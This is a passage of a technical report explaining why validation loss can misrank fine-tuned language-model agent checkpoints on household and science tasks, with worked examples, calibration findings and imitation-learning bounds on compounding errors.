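# Why validation loss can be a poor guide to out-of-distribution task success in fine-tuned language-model agents

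## How a language-model agent is fine-tuned, validated and tested

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers often build one by training an existing model further on recordings of an expert at work. They commonly decide when to stop by checking the validation loss, which measures the model's error in predicting expert actions in recordings kept out of the training data. In several experiments, the validation loss began to rise early in training while the agent went on completing more of its tasks, so choosing a version of the model by validation loss gives a different result from choosing by task success.

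Both measurements come out of the same pipeline, and a single household task is enough to follow it from end to end.

### From a recorded episode to a training example

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a household simulator with a visual and a text version of every scene. The text version works like an old adventure game: it describes a room, the player types a command such as "go to drawer 1", and it prints what happened. Each game has one goal, and the player must usually search to reach it, because the opening description lists the furniture and fixtures (the "receptacles") but not their contents.

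*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) includes part of an episode in which the goal is to put a candle in a drawer. The episode starts in a bathroom with two countertops, four drawers, a toilet and several other fixtures. The expert looks around but learns nothing new, then walks to the toilet, where it finds three spray bottles and no candle. It then heads for the first drawer. A successful episode continues until the expert finds a candle, picks it up and puts it in a drawer.

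The expert here is a script that breaks the goal into subgoals (find the object, pick it up, find the right receptacle, place it) and pursues them in order, adjusting to what it finds. In other studies the expert is a person or a stronger language model. An expert trajectory is the record of one episode by any of these experts, including the task, observations and actions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to reproduce given outputs, in this case the actions in expert trajectories. Researchers in imitation learning call this behaviour cloning. Ferraz and colleagues store each trajectory as a conversation in the format chat models already use, with the observations as the user's messages and the expert's commands as the assistant's replies. A fixed opening message lists the available kinds of command and asks for one command per reply. The candle episode becomes one training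 conversation, with a reply to learn for every step the expert took. The researchers fine-tune only on episodes in which the scripted expert succeeded, which were 1,704 of the 1,748 recorded for the three kinds of task in their training data.

### Which tokens count towards the loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens the expert used.

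The loss is computed only on the tokens of the expert's actions. The observations remain in the model's context, the text on which it bases its predictions, but are excluded from the loss because the environment writes them. The agent only has to read the sentence about the spray bottles and produce a sensible command in response. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of agent training from Stanford and New York University, follows the same convention.

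Validation loss is the average negative log-probability per token that the model gives to expert actions in held-out trajectories:

$$
L_{\text{val}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\log \pi_\theta\left(a^{*}_{i,t,j}\mid h^{*}_{i,t},\,a^{*}_{i,t,<j}\right)
$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π for the probabilities it assigns. a* with subscripts i, t and j is the j-th token of the action the expert took at step t of trajectory i. The history h* contains the task and everything in that trajectory up to that step, and the last term contains the earlier tokens of the same action. N is the total number of action tokens.

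Suppose the expert's next command is "go to drawer 1", each of its four words is one token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.99, 0.5 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.11, 0.01, 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.26. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. Most of the loss here comes from the third token, which names the type of receptacle the expert will visit and to which the model gave a probability of only 0.5. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, a long command such as "take candle 1 from countertop 2" counts more than a one-word command such as "look".

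The history h*, like the action a*, comes from the expert. When the model predicts the expert's third command, its context holds the expert's first two commands and the observations that followed them, even if the model would have issued different commands. If the model had put most of its probability on searching a countertop first, the loss would record the low probability it gave to the expert's command, and the next prediction would still use the expert's history.

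In a rollout, an episode in which the model itself acts, nothing puts it back on the expert's path. If it walks to the countertop, it sees what is there and must continue from that point, so an early mistake can lead to others. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* notes that more expert demonstrations never directly show a model how to recover from its own errors, because the expert's choices produced every situation in them. In ALFWorld, for example, the game displays only a message that nothing happens when a command fails. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent with no randomness in its choices tended to repeat the failed command, and they had to add a procedure that tried other commands after a failure.

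### Training, checkpoints and rollouts

One pass through the training data is an epoch. Fine-tuning usually runs for several epochs, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* saves one after every epoch in its question-answering experiments. Ferraz and colleagues tested the model every five epochs in a fifty-epoch experiment. A single training run therefore produces several candidate agents, and the developers have to choose which to keep.

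Many studies, including Ferraz and colleagues', use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are narrow matrices, r (the rank) is their shared inner dimension and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, which Ferraz and colleagues use, B and A together hold 65,536, less than half a percent as many. This makes it possible to train a model with eight billion weights on a single graphics processor, and checkpoints take little storage because only the added matrices change. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* instead updates every weight when training its question-answering agents.

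Researchers test a checkpoint by letting it act. The model must turn its probabilities into a command, and the simplest method is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position. Other studies draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same model can behave differently on two attempts. Greedy decoding removes that source of variation, but others can remain. In Ferraz and colleagues' experiments, the random seed still affected details of the environment, such as where objects lay.

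The success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. In ALFWorld, an episode either succeeds or fails, and the agent normally has 50 steps to finish. ScienceWorld, the other environment in Ferraz and colleagues' study, is a text world of rooms and equipment with tasks from an elementary-school science curriculum, such as boiling a substance, growing a plant or testing whether a material conducts electricity. Episodes are scored from −1 to 1, and the researchers count only a score of 1 as success. Because some tasks are long, they allow between 50 and 150 steps, depending on how many the scripted expert needs.

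Rollouts take more work than computing validation loss, which requires only one pass over each recorded trajectory. A rollout needs a working environment and a new decision at every step. The measured success rate is also coarse when there are few test tasks. With 61 tasks, one more success raises the rate by 1.6 percentage points. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* averages eight attempts at each ALFWorld test task to reduce noise.

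### The case for early stopping

Early stopping means ending training, or keeping the checkpoint, where validation loss is lowest. The practice is much older than language-model agents. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, describes the usual recipe:

1. Split the available data into a training set and a validation set, for example two to one.
2. Train on the first and measure the error on the second from time to time, for example after every fifth epoch.
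3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check.
4. Keep the weights from that previous check.

A network with many adjustable weights can keep reducing its error on the training examples by fitting their peculiarities. This is overfitting, and at some point it causes the network's error on other examples to rise. Developers use the validation set to detect when that happens.

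Validation error can have many local minima during training. In one of Prechelt's runs, it passed through 16 before severe overfitting set in at about epoch 400, and the lowest came at epoch 205. Prechelt compared 14 stopping criteria across 1,296 training runs on 12 problems. Criteria that stopped training later gave test errors about 4% lower but took roughly four times as long. Every criterion returned the weights with the lowest validation error reached before stopping. Prechelt was testing how long to wait for that minimum, and took for granted that it was the right point to look for.

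That was a modest assumption for those networks, which classified examples or estimated quantities, because their validation and test errors were the same calculation on different random portions of one dataset. For an agent, early stopping on validation loss assumes that the checkpoint that best predicts an expert's recorded actions will also complete the most tasks when it acts for itself. One sensible argument for this is that a model that matched the expert exactly in every situation would succeed as often as the expert does. But fine-tuned models do not match the expert exactly, and it does not follow that, of two imperfect models, the one with the lower loss will complete more tasks.

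Early stopping is one selection rule, a procedure for deciding which checkpoint to keep. A more direct rule is to run every checkpoint on a development set, a group of tasks reserved for this choice, and keep the one with the highest success rate. The development set must be separate from the test tasks used to report results, or the reported success rate will be biased upward.

Three claims are easily confused. The first is that validation loss ranks checkpoints badly. The second is that longer training helps, which could be true in one environment and false in another even if validation loss ranks checkpoints badly in both. The third is that some other selection rule reliably finds a better checkpoint. This claim needs its own evidence, because the other rule could be unreliable too.

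### Three degrees of novelty

Prechelt writes in *Early Stopping*, a companion account of the same experiments, that validation error is an unbiased estimate of a network's real performance if the data are representative. For an agent, whether the data are representative depends on how much its future tasks differ from those in the recordings.

The mildest novelty is an unseen instance, a new case of a kind of task in the training data. For example, an agent trained to put objects away might have to put a candle in a drawer in a bathroom it has never visited. The fixtures are in different places, but the routine of searching, picking up and placing still works. Performance on unseen instances counts as in-distribution here.

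An unseen task type is a kind of task that is absent from the training data but takes place in the same environment. Suppose the training trajectories cover putting objects away, examining them under a lamp and cleaning them, and the agent must now heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The rooms and rules are familiar, and the opening message may even list the heating command, but no expert trajectory has shown when to use it. In this report, "out-of-distribution" mainly refers to unseen task types. Some are closer to the training data than others. For example, putting two objects away requires a longer plan but no new command.

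An unseen environment differs from the training environment in its observations, actions or rules. For example, an agent trained in ALFWorld could be tested in ScienceWorld, where it must connect electrical components and pour liquids. This is a greater distribution shift than new task types within one environment, and success on those is only weak evidence that the agent will succeed in an unseen environment.

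Published labels do not always follow these distinctions. ALFWorld has two official evaluation sets, "seen" and "unseen", both with the same six task types as the training data. The "seen" set uses rooms from the training data, with objects in different positions and quantities. The "unseen" set uses new rooms with different receptacles and layouts, and Shridhar and colleagues describe it as a measure of out-of-distribution generalisation. The out-of-distribution label made sense for a simulator with a visual side, where a new room can look very different, but an agent that works from text only reads a new list of familiar furniture.

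Ferraz and colleagues argue that holding out tasks within each type leaves the test close to the training data. As evidence, they report that an ordinary LoRA fine-tune of the openly available model Qwen 2.5-7B completed 94.1% of the official "unseen" tasks, against 89.6% for the rule-based expert. For a harder test, they divided the task types into two groups, fine-tuned only on the group they call "easy", and reported results for each group separately.

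| Task type | Example goal | Training tasks | Official "unseen" tasks | Role in Ferraz and colleagues' split |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pick and place | put a candle in drawer | 790 | 24 | easy: in the training data |
| Examine in light | examine the book with the lamp | 308 | 18 | easy: in the training data |
| Clean and place | put a clean knife in drawer | 650 | 31 | easy: in the training data |
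| Heat and place | put a hot mug in cabinet | 459 | 23 | hard: held out |
| Cool and place | put a cool apple in microwave | 533 | 21 | hard: held out |
| Pick two and place | put two candles in drawer | 813 | 17 | hard: held out |

All 134 tasks in the official set are unseen instances of familiar types for an agent fine-tuned on all six types, but 61 of them are of unseen types for an agent fine-tuned only on the easy types, which leaves 73 that are unseen instances of familiar types. A reader therefore needs to know which task types were in the training data, as well as the name of the split, to tell what kind of generalisation a success rate measures. The validation loss in Ferraz and colleagues' experiment comes only from trajectories of the easy types, so a developer who used it to choose an agent for heating and cooling tasks would be relying on trajectories that contain no example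 of either.

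## What validation loss measures, and how it can rise while decisions improve

Validation loss depends on the probability the model gives each token of the expert's action, while a greedy rollout depends only on which option ranks first. If there are two possible actions, an agent that gives the right one a probability of 0.51 behaves the same as one that gives it 0.99, although their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. A checkpoint can therefore make more right decisions than an earlier one and still have a higher loss.

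### Ten decisions at two checkpoints

Suppose a validation set contains ten decisions. Each is a choice between two one-token actions, and the expert always took the right one.

| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right action | 0.6 in seven cases, 0.4 in three | 0.99 in nine cases, 0.0001 in one |
| Validation loss | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy with greedy decoding | 70% | 90% |
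| Expected accuracy with sampling | 54% | 89% |

At the early checkpoint, each right decision adds 0.51 to the summed loss and each wrong one adds 0.92. At the later checkpoint, the nine right decisions add 0.01 each, while the single mistake adds 9.21, or 99% of the total. Early stopping would keep the early checkpoint, which makes three mistakes instead of one.

The logarithm causes this imbalance. Raising the probability of a right action from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.50, and raising it further can lower the loss by at most another 0.01. Reducing the probability from 0.4 to 0.0001 raises the loss by 8.29, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If the later checkpoint had given the right action a probability of 0.01 in its one bad case, its loss would have been 0.47 and early stopping would have kept it, although its greedy decisions would have been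 the same.

A very low loss is still good evidence that most decisions are right. In this example, greedy decoding always picks an action whose probability is above one half, so the loss on each wrong decision is at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). An average loss of 0.05 would therefore mean that at most 7% of decisions were wrong, while an average loss of 0.63 only rules out error rates above 91%.

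When the agent samples its actions, its expected accuracy on a single decision is the average probability of the right action. That average rises from 54% to 89% here, so accuracy still improves while the loss gets worse. Greater confidence alone can have the same effect. Suppose the early checkpoint kept its seven right and three wrong rankings but moved every 0.6 to 0.99 and every 0.4 to 0.01. Greedy accuracy would stay at 70%, sampled accuracy would rise from 54% to 70%, and the loss would more than double, to 1.39. Confidence in a wrong action does harm if the agent can try again, because five independent attempts include the right action at least once 92% of the time when its probability is 0.4, but almost never when it is 0.0001.

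### How much accuracy must rise to offset confidence

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out how much accuracy a model must gain to keep its loss level as its confidence grows. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two rank checkpoints identically.) In their simplified setting there are two options, and the model gives the option it ranks first the same probability c, its confidence, in every decision. If its accuracy is a, the loss is

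$$
L = -a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)
$$

The early checkpoint above fits this exactly, with c = 0.6 and a = 0.7. Solving for the accuracy a′ at which a checkpoint with a different confidence c′ has the same loss gives

$$
a' = \frac{L+\log(1-c')}{\log(1-c')-\log c'}
$$

| Confidence of the new checkpoint | Accuracy at which its loss is still 0.63 |
|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 67.5% |
| 0.8 | 70.5% |
| 0.9 | 76.0% |
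| 0.99 | 86.5% |
| 0.9999 | 93.1% |

By this formula, a checkpoint with 99% confidence and 85% accuracy has a higher loss than the early checkpoint with 70% accuracy. A checkpoint with 70% confidence and 68% accuracy has a lower loss than the early one, although it makes more mistakes.

To look for the effect in an actual training run, the researchers then trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On held-out strings of similar length, accuracy rose as loss fell, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, checkpoints with higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident. This was one artificial task with no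 fine-tuning. But loss was a poor way to rank checkpoints on the longer strings even when the researchers measured it on those strings, and developers of agents for new task types often have only in-distribution recordings to measure it on.

### Why confidence keeps growing

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved why confidence grows in a simple case, that of linear classifiers trained on separable data. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines the class, and its size determines the confidence. Data are separable if some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly.

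Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its weights by the same number above one changes no decision but makes every right answer more confident, which lowers the training loss. No finite set of weights minimises that loss, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, keeps enlarging them. After t steps the weights are

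$$
w(t) = \hat{w}\log t+\rho(t)
$$

Here ŵ describes the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, and ρ is a remainder that grows far more slowly than log t. The weights therefore grow without limit while their direction converges.

If a held-out example lies on the wrong side of that boundary, its loss grows in proportion to log t. A single such example eventually makes the validation loss rise. Meanwhile the boundary may still be improving, so the error rate can fall.

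Larger weights alone can raise the loss. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.88 to its chosen label on each of ten held-out examples, and nine of its choices are correct. Doubling all the weights raises its average loss from 0.33 to 0.42 but leaves all ten decisions unchanged.

Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a neural network they trained to classify small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The error didn't fall steadily, and rose from 10.4% at epoch 100 to 11.1% at epoch 200. The researchers advise developers to use validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop training.

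Their theorem covers linear models and plain gradient descent with no penalty on large weights. They also show that Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, settles on a different boundary. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant of it, so the theorem does not guarantee that an agent's decisions will improve as its loss rises. Outside these conditions, enlarging the weights can still lower the training loss whenever a model has already fitted its training examples.

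*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) documented the resulting overconfidence in the image classifiers of the time. A model is well calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. A five-layer network of a 1998 design was close to well calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much more confident than its accuracy justified. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting on the loss. The researchers linked miscalibration to larger networks and weaker regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting), but did not claim to have shown the cause.

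They recommend a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by one number chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. This does not affect accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, but it can change how checkpoints compare on loss. In the ten-decision example, using the best temperature for each checkpoint gives a loss of 0.61 for the early one and 0.48 for the later one, so the more accurate checkpoint now also has the lower loss.

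Fine-tuned language models often show similar overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7%, while expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1%.

In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) tracked a single fine-tuning run across epochs. They invented 120 facts, wrote 30 question-and-answer versions of each, and fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20 of the versions with LoRA. On the other ten versions, loss reached its minimum of 0.216 at epoch 4 and rose 60% to 0.346 by epoch 12, while accuracy fell by only about three percentage points under both greedy decoding and sampling. The rise in loss greatly overstated the damage, but early stopping would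 still have selected the most accurate checkpoint, because accuracy also peaked at epoch 4. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) fine-tuned a smaller language model to detect stigmatising statements about stuttering. Its average validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, but its average classification score, which changed little in between, was highest at epoch 15.

Fine-tuning does not always make a model overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence in a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had degraded it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that calibration could change considerably after a single epoch. Developers therefore have to measure an agent's calibration rather than infer it from the number of epochs.

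### When several actions are equally good

Household tasks often have more than one right action, unlike the ten-decision example, where only the expert's action was right. An agent looking for a candle may do as well by starting with the countertop as by following the expert to a drawer, but the loss depends only on the probability the agent assigns to the expert's recorded command.

Suppose the two starting points are equally good and the experts in the recordings chose each of them half the time. A checkpoint that gives each command a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on this choice. A later checkpoint gives the countertop 0.95 and the drawer 0.05. Its loss is 0.05 when the expert went to the countertop and 3.00 when the expert went to the drawer. The average is 1.52, more than double the earlier loss, although both agents always make a good choice.

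Differences in wording have the same effect. An agent that searches the web might type "Casablanca release year" where the expert typed "when did Casablanca come out". The results would be much the same, but the model may have given the expert's words a low probability. Wording can vary a great deal when agents write search queries or code, but very little in ALFWorld, where the commands are fixed.

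Training on one recorded answer also lowers the probability of the others. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) includes a short proof for a model that gives each candidate answer s a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. For any candidate s′ other than the recorded one, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{s'}} = P(s'\mid x) > 0
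$$

where x is the input. Gradient descent moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss, so it lowers the score of s′. The formula is the same whether s′ is a good alternative or a mistake.

For the same reason, two checkpoints with equal losses can have opposite results. Suppose each gives the expert's command a probability of 0.4 and puts the remaining 0.6 on a single other command, which differs between the two. Both have a loss of 0.92, and greedy decoding picks the other command in both cases. If the first checkpoint's choice works as well as the expert's command and the second's doesn't work, the first always succeeds and the second always fails.

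*Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) constructs a case in which minimising the loss selects the worse model. Each question has three possible answers, two of them correct. One model gives each correct answer a probability of 1/2 and is never wrong. The other models give 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong one, and there is a model for every way of choosing which correct answer gets 5/8 on each question. If every training question appears only once, one of these models gives 5/8 to every answer the expert gave. Its training loss is 0.47, against 0.69 for the model that is never wrong.

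This proof is about training loss. On new questions, the rival would favour the expert's answer only half the time and its loss would average 1.27, so the failure would show up on a validation set. Validation loss would not distinguish the two checkpoints that both have a loss of 0.92, because it does not depend on whether the alternative works.

Dhanakshirur and colleagues' remedy is a penalty that discourages the model from spreading its probability over many tokens. The penalty raised accuracy on mathematics and coding benchmarks, which suggests that greater confidence can improve a model's decisions as well as distort its loss.

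### When a few tokens decide the task

Validation loss gives every token in an agent's commands equal weight, though many are routine. In ALFWorld, "to" follows "go" almost automatically, while the name of the object or receptacle can decide whether the episode succeeds.

Suppose an episode contains 100 action tokens, and two of them, each a choice between two options, decide the outcome. One checkpoint assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of the 98 routine tokens and 0.4 to the right option in both choices. Its average loss per token is 0.028, and greedy decoding gets both choices wrong. A second checkpoint assigns 0.95 to each routine token and 0.9 to the right option in both choices. Its loss is almost twice as high, at 0.052, but greedy decoding gets every token right.

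In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in models that read long documents. They proposed computing perplexity only on key tokens, which are easy to predict from the whole document but much harder without its distant parts. They reported a correlation of −0.96 between this measure and scores on long-document benchmarks, far stronger than for ordinary perplexity. Key tokens made up only 1.42% of the tokens evaluated in the government reports used by *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026).

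The same measure did worse on shorter texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared several styles of step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with results, while two versions of the key-token measure had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62. A rule for picking the important tokens in long documents may therefore pick the wrong ones in an agent's short commands.

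Veličković and colleagues proved an extreme version of the averaging problem for Transformers that copy bit strings. If a model confidently copies one string at any length, then when the strings are long enough, it miscopies another string that differs by a single bit under greedy decoding. As the strings get longer, the difference between the model's average losses on the two strings shrinks towards zero.

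An average can also mislead when a few tokens with very high losses dominate it, as happened in the fine-tuning run on invented facts. By epoch 12 the median token had a loss of almost zero, while the loss at the 95th percentile had risen from about 1.0 to 1.5. Most of the worst cases were fill-in-the-blank questions on which the model gave more probability to a question mark than to the missing name, even though it correctly answered differently worded questions about the same facts. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that confident errors on non-essential tokens do little harm to the task. They found that the gap between right and wrong answers kept widening after validation loss had started to rise.

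Average loss is sometimes a reliable guide. Guo, Dennis and colleagues also compared 18 checkpoints of small story-writing models that differed only in size, learning rate and length of training. Checkpoints with lower average loss almost always got higher grades when a language model graded their stories, with a rank correlation of −0.98. The correlation disappeared among models trained to imitate only another model's most probable predictions, which lowers the loss on typical tokens and raises it on rare ones.

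### What these mechanisms leave unexplained

Growing confidence, equally good actions and averaging over tokens all allow success to rise along with the loss, but none of them guarantees that it will. In the ten-decision example, the loss rose from 0.63 to 0.93 while the number of right decisions rose from seven to nine. A checkpoint with 90% confidence in every decision would have a loss of 0.76 if it still made seven right decisions, and 0.98 if it made only six. The loss rises in all three cases, so a developer can't tell from the loss curve whether decisions have improved, stayed the same or got worse.

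The theory also has little bearing on new task types. A wider margin is a reason to expect fewer errors on examples that resemble the training data, but not to expect that an agent fine-tuned on placing, examining and cleaning objects will get better at heating them.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when they fine-tuned models on worked solutions for more epochs, validation loss and confidence both rose, and the models solved more benchmark problems. They found measures that correlated with the improvement but no definitive cause. They suggest that repetition may draw out abilities the model acquired in its original training, but leave the explanation as an open problem.

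For agents there is a further gap, because all the calculations above treat each decision in isolation.

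## From single steps to whole episodes and new tasks

In a rollout, one mistake can take the agent off the expert's path. Success then depends on what the agent does next, and validation loss does not measure that.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's mistakes can compound until their cost grows with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. An episode has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert reaches, the agent disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of steps. If J is the expected total cost of an episode, π the agent and π* the expert, then

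$$
J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon
$$

For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the bound takes four steps to derive:

1. Start the agent and the expert in the same episode, with the same luck in the environment. They stay in identical situations until they first choose different actions, so their first disagreement always happens in a situation the expert reached.
2. Let ε_t be the disagreement rate at step t. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t, and the chance of any disagreement during the episode is at most the sum of these rates, which is Tε.
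3. If they never disagree, the agent's cost equals the expert's. Once they have disagreed, ε no longer constrains the agent, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. That adds at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

The bound contains a square because every step can add a penalty. If the only penalty is for failing the task, the total for an episode is at most 1, and the agent's failure rate exceeds the expert's by at most Tε. An agent that disagrees with a perfect expert on 1% of steps would then complete at least 70% of 30-step tasks.

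Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which mistakes can accumulate this fast, where each prediction depends on the one before. By their formula, a model that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output averages 3.9 mistakes over 30 steps when given its own, compared with 0.3 if mistakes did not compound.

The worst case also assumes that the agent never recovers. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, in which the extra cost is at most uTε. T is the number of steps in the episode, ε is the agent's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the episode's cost if the expert takes over right after it. In the proof, the agent hands control to the expert one step earlier each time. Each change lowers the cost by at most u times the agent's error rate at that step, and adding these up over all T steps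 gives uTε. If an expert could repair any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the episode is. Validation loss measures neither the agent's error rate in the situations it reaches nor how much an error adds to the episode's cost.

### A worse imitator that completes more tasks

Suppose two agents attempt a 30-step task, and each fails only if it makes an error and does not recover. Agent A errs on 1% of steps and never recovers, perhaps because it repeats a failed command until time runs out. It succeeds in 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of episodes. Agent B errs on 5% of steps but recovers from 95% of its errors. It therefore makes an unrecovered error on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of steps and succeeds in 0.9975³⁰, or 93%, of episodes.

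If every action is a single token and the agents sample their actions, giving the expert's action probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, their validation losses are 0.010 and 0.051. Early stopping would keep Agent A, although Agent B is the better agent. The gap between their success rates widens as episodes get longer:

| Steps in the episode | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
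| 30 | 74% | 93% |
| 50 | 61% | 88% |
| 100 | 37% | 78% |

Agent B stays ahead as long as it recovers from more than 80% of its errors. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that recovery takes no extra steps. But walking back from a wrong room does use steps, so a tight step limit would shrink Agent B's lead. Still, Agent B averages only 1.5 errors in a 30-step episode, so a 50-step limit, as in ALFWorld, would leave it enough steps to recover from most of them.

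The example shows only that the reversal is possible. Researchers have reported web agents that performed worse as they got better at imitating an expert. But training can also improve imitation and recovery together, and then the loss would rank the checkpoints correctly.

### When low loss does guarantee success

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that quadratic growth is not inevitable. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that language-model developers use. Let J now stand for expected total reward, R for the largest total reward an episode can give (1 if the only reward is for success), n for the number of expert trajectories and Π for the set of policies the model can represent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ in that set with the lowest training loss satisfies

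$$
J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}
$$

The episode's length does not appear because the proof counts disagreements per episode instead of per step. The chance that the agent and expert disagree somewhere in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting, so switching from the situations the expert encounters to those the agent encounters adds no extra factor.

A simpler calculation shows how log-loss can guarantee success. For one recorded episode, the loss summed over all the expert's actions is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent would choose every one of them. If the expert is deterministic and always succeeds, an agent that samples its actions must therefore succeed at least as often as

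$$
e^{-L_{\text{episode}}}
$$

where L_episode is the average summed loss on new episodes of the same kind. An average of 0.05 guarantees a success rate of at least 95%, whether the episode has five steps or five hundred.

This is a lower bound, and an agent may do far better. Agent A's summed loss over 30 steps is 0.30, which guarantees a success rate of at least 74%, exactly what it achieves. Agent B's summed loss is 1.54, which guarantees only 21%, but it achieves 93% because most of its departures from the expert do no harm. When loss is near zero, the lower bound is close to 100%, so every agent must have a high success rate. At higher losses the bound is lower, and an agent with higher loss can succeed more often than one with lower loss.

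Fine-tuned agents are often in that second region. With 30 commands of four tokens each, guaranteeing 90% success would take a validation loss below 0.0009 per token. At 0.05 per token, which looks like a low loss, the guaranteed success rate is about 0.2%.

The theorem also has conditions. The set of policies must contain the expert (realizability), and the set's effective size must not grow with the length of the episode, which is plausible for a language model because it uses the same weights at every step. The expert must also be deterministic. If its choices vary, the guaranteed error shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it can take four times as many trajectories. The guarantee covers the policy that minimises the training loss, not every checkpoint saved during training.

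In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the imitator had the same network design as the expert, so exact imitation was possible. Longer episodes did not noticeably widen the gap between imitator and expert in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. The gap did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the more complex network needed to represent the expert on longer sequences.

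If no available policy can match the expert, the bound can again depend on episode length. For cloning that minimises disagreements, the bound on reward lost relative to the expert includes R times the episode length times the unavoidable disagreement rate, which Foster and colleagues say is tight in general. A stricter measure of the mismatch removes the dependence on length. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that an imitator that can't avoid all mistakes must interact with the environment to learn which ones are harmful. Validation loss can't provide that information because it is computed without interaction.

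Foster and colleagues make the same point with a two-step task. The expert's first action follows a complicated pattern that takes many recordings to learn, while its second is easy to learn and can repair any mistake in the first. A learner that can ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches needs only a few episodes to match the expert's reward, without ever learning to imitate the first action. Foster and colleagues call the example contrived, and they prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, asking the expert this way cannot improve on ordinary cloning in general.

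### Neighbouring checkpoints with similar losses

Even when cloning should be easy, checkpoints with almost the same loss can act very differently. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to imitate an expert controlling a simulated two-legged walker. The expert and the simulator were deterministic, the imitator could represent the kind of policy the expert used, and the training data contained 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward in rollouts swung sharply throughout training, even between consecutive weight updates.

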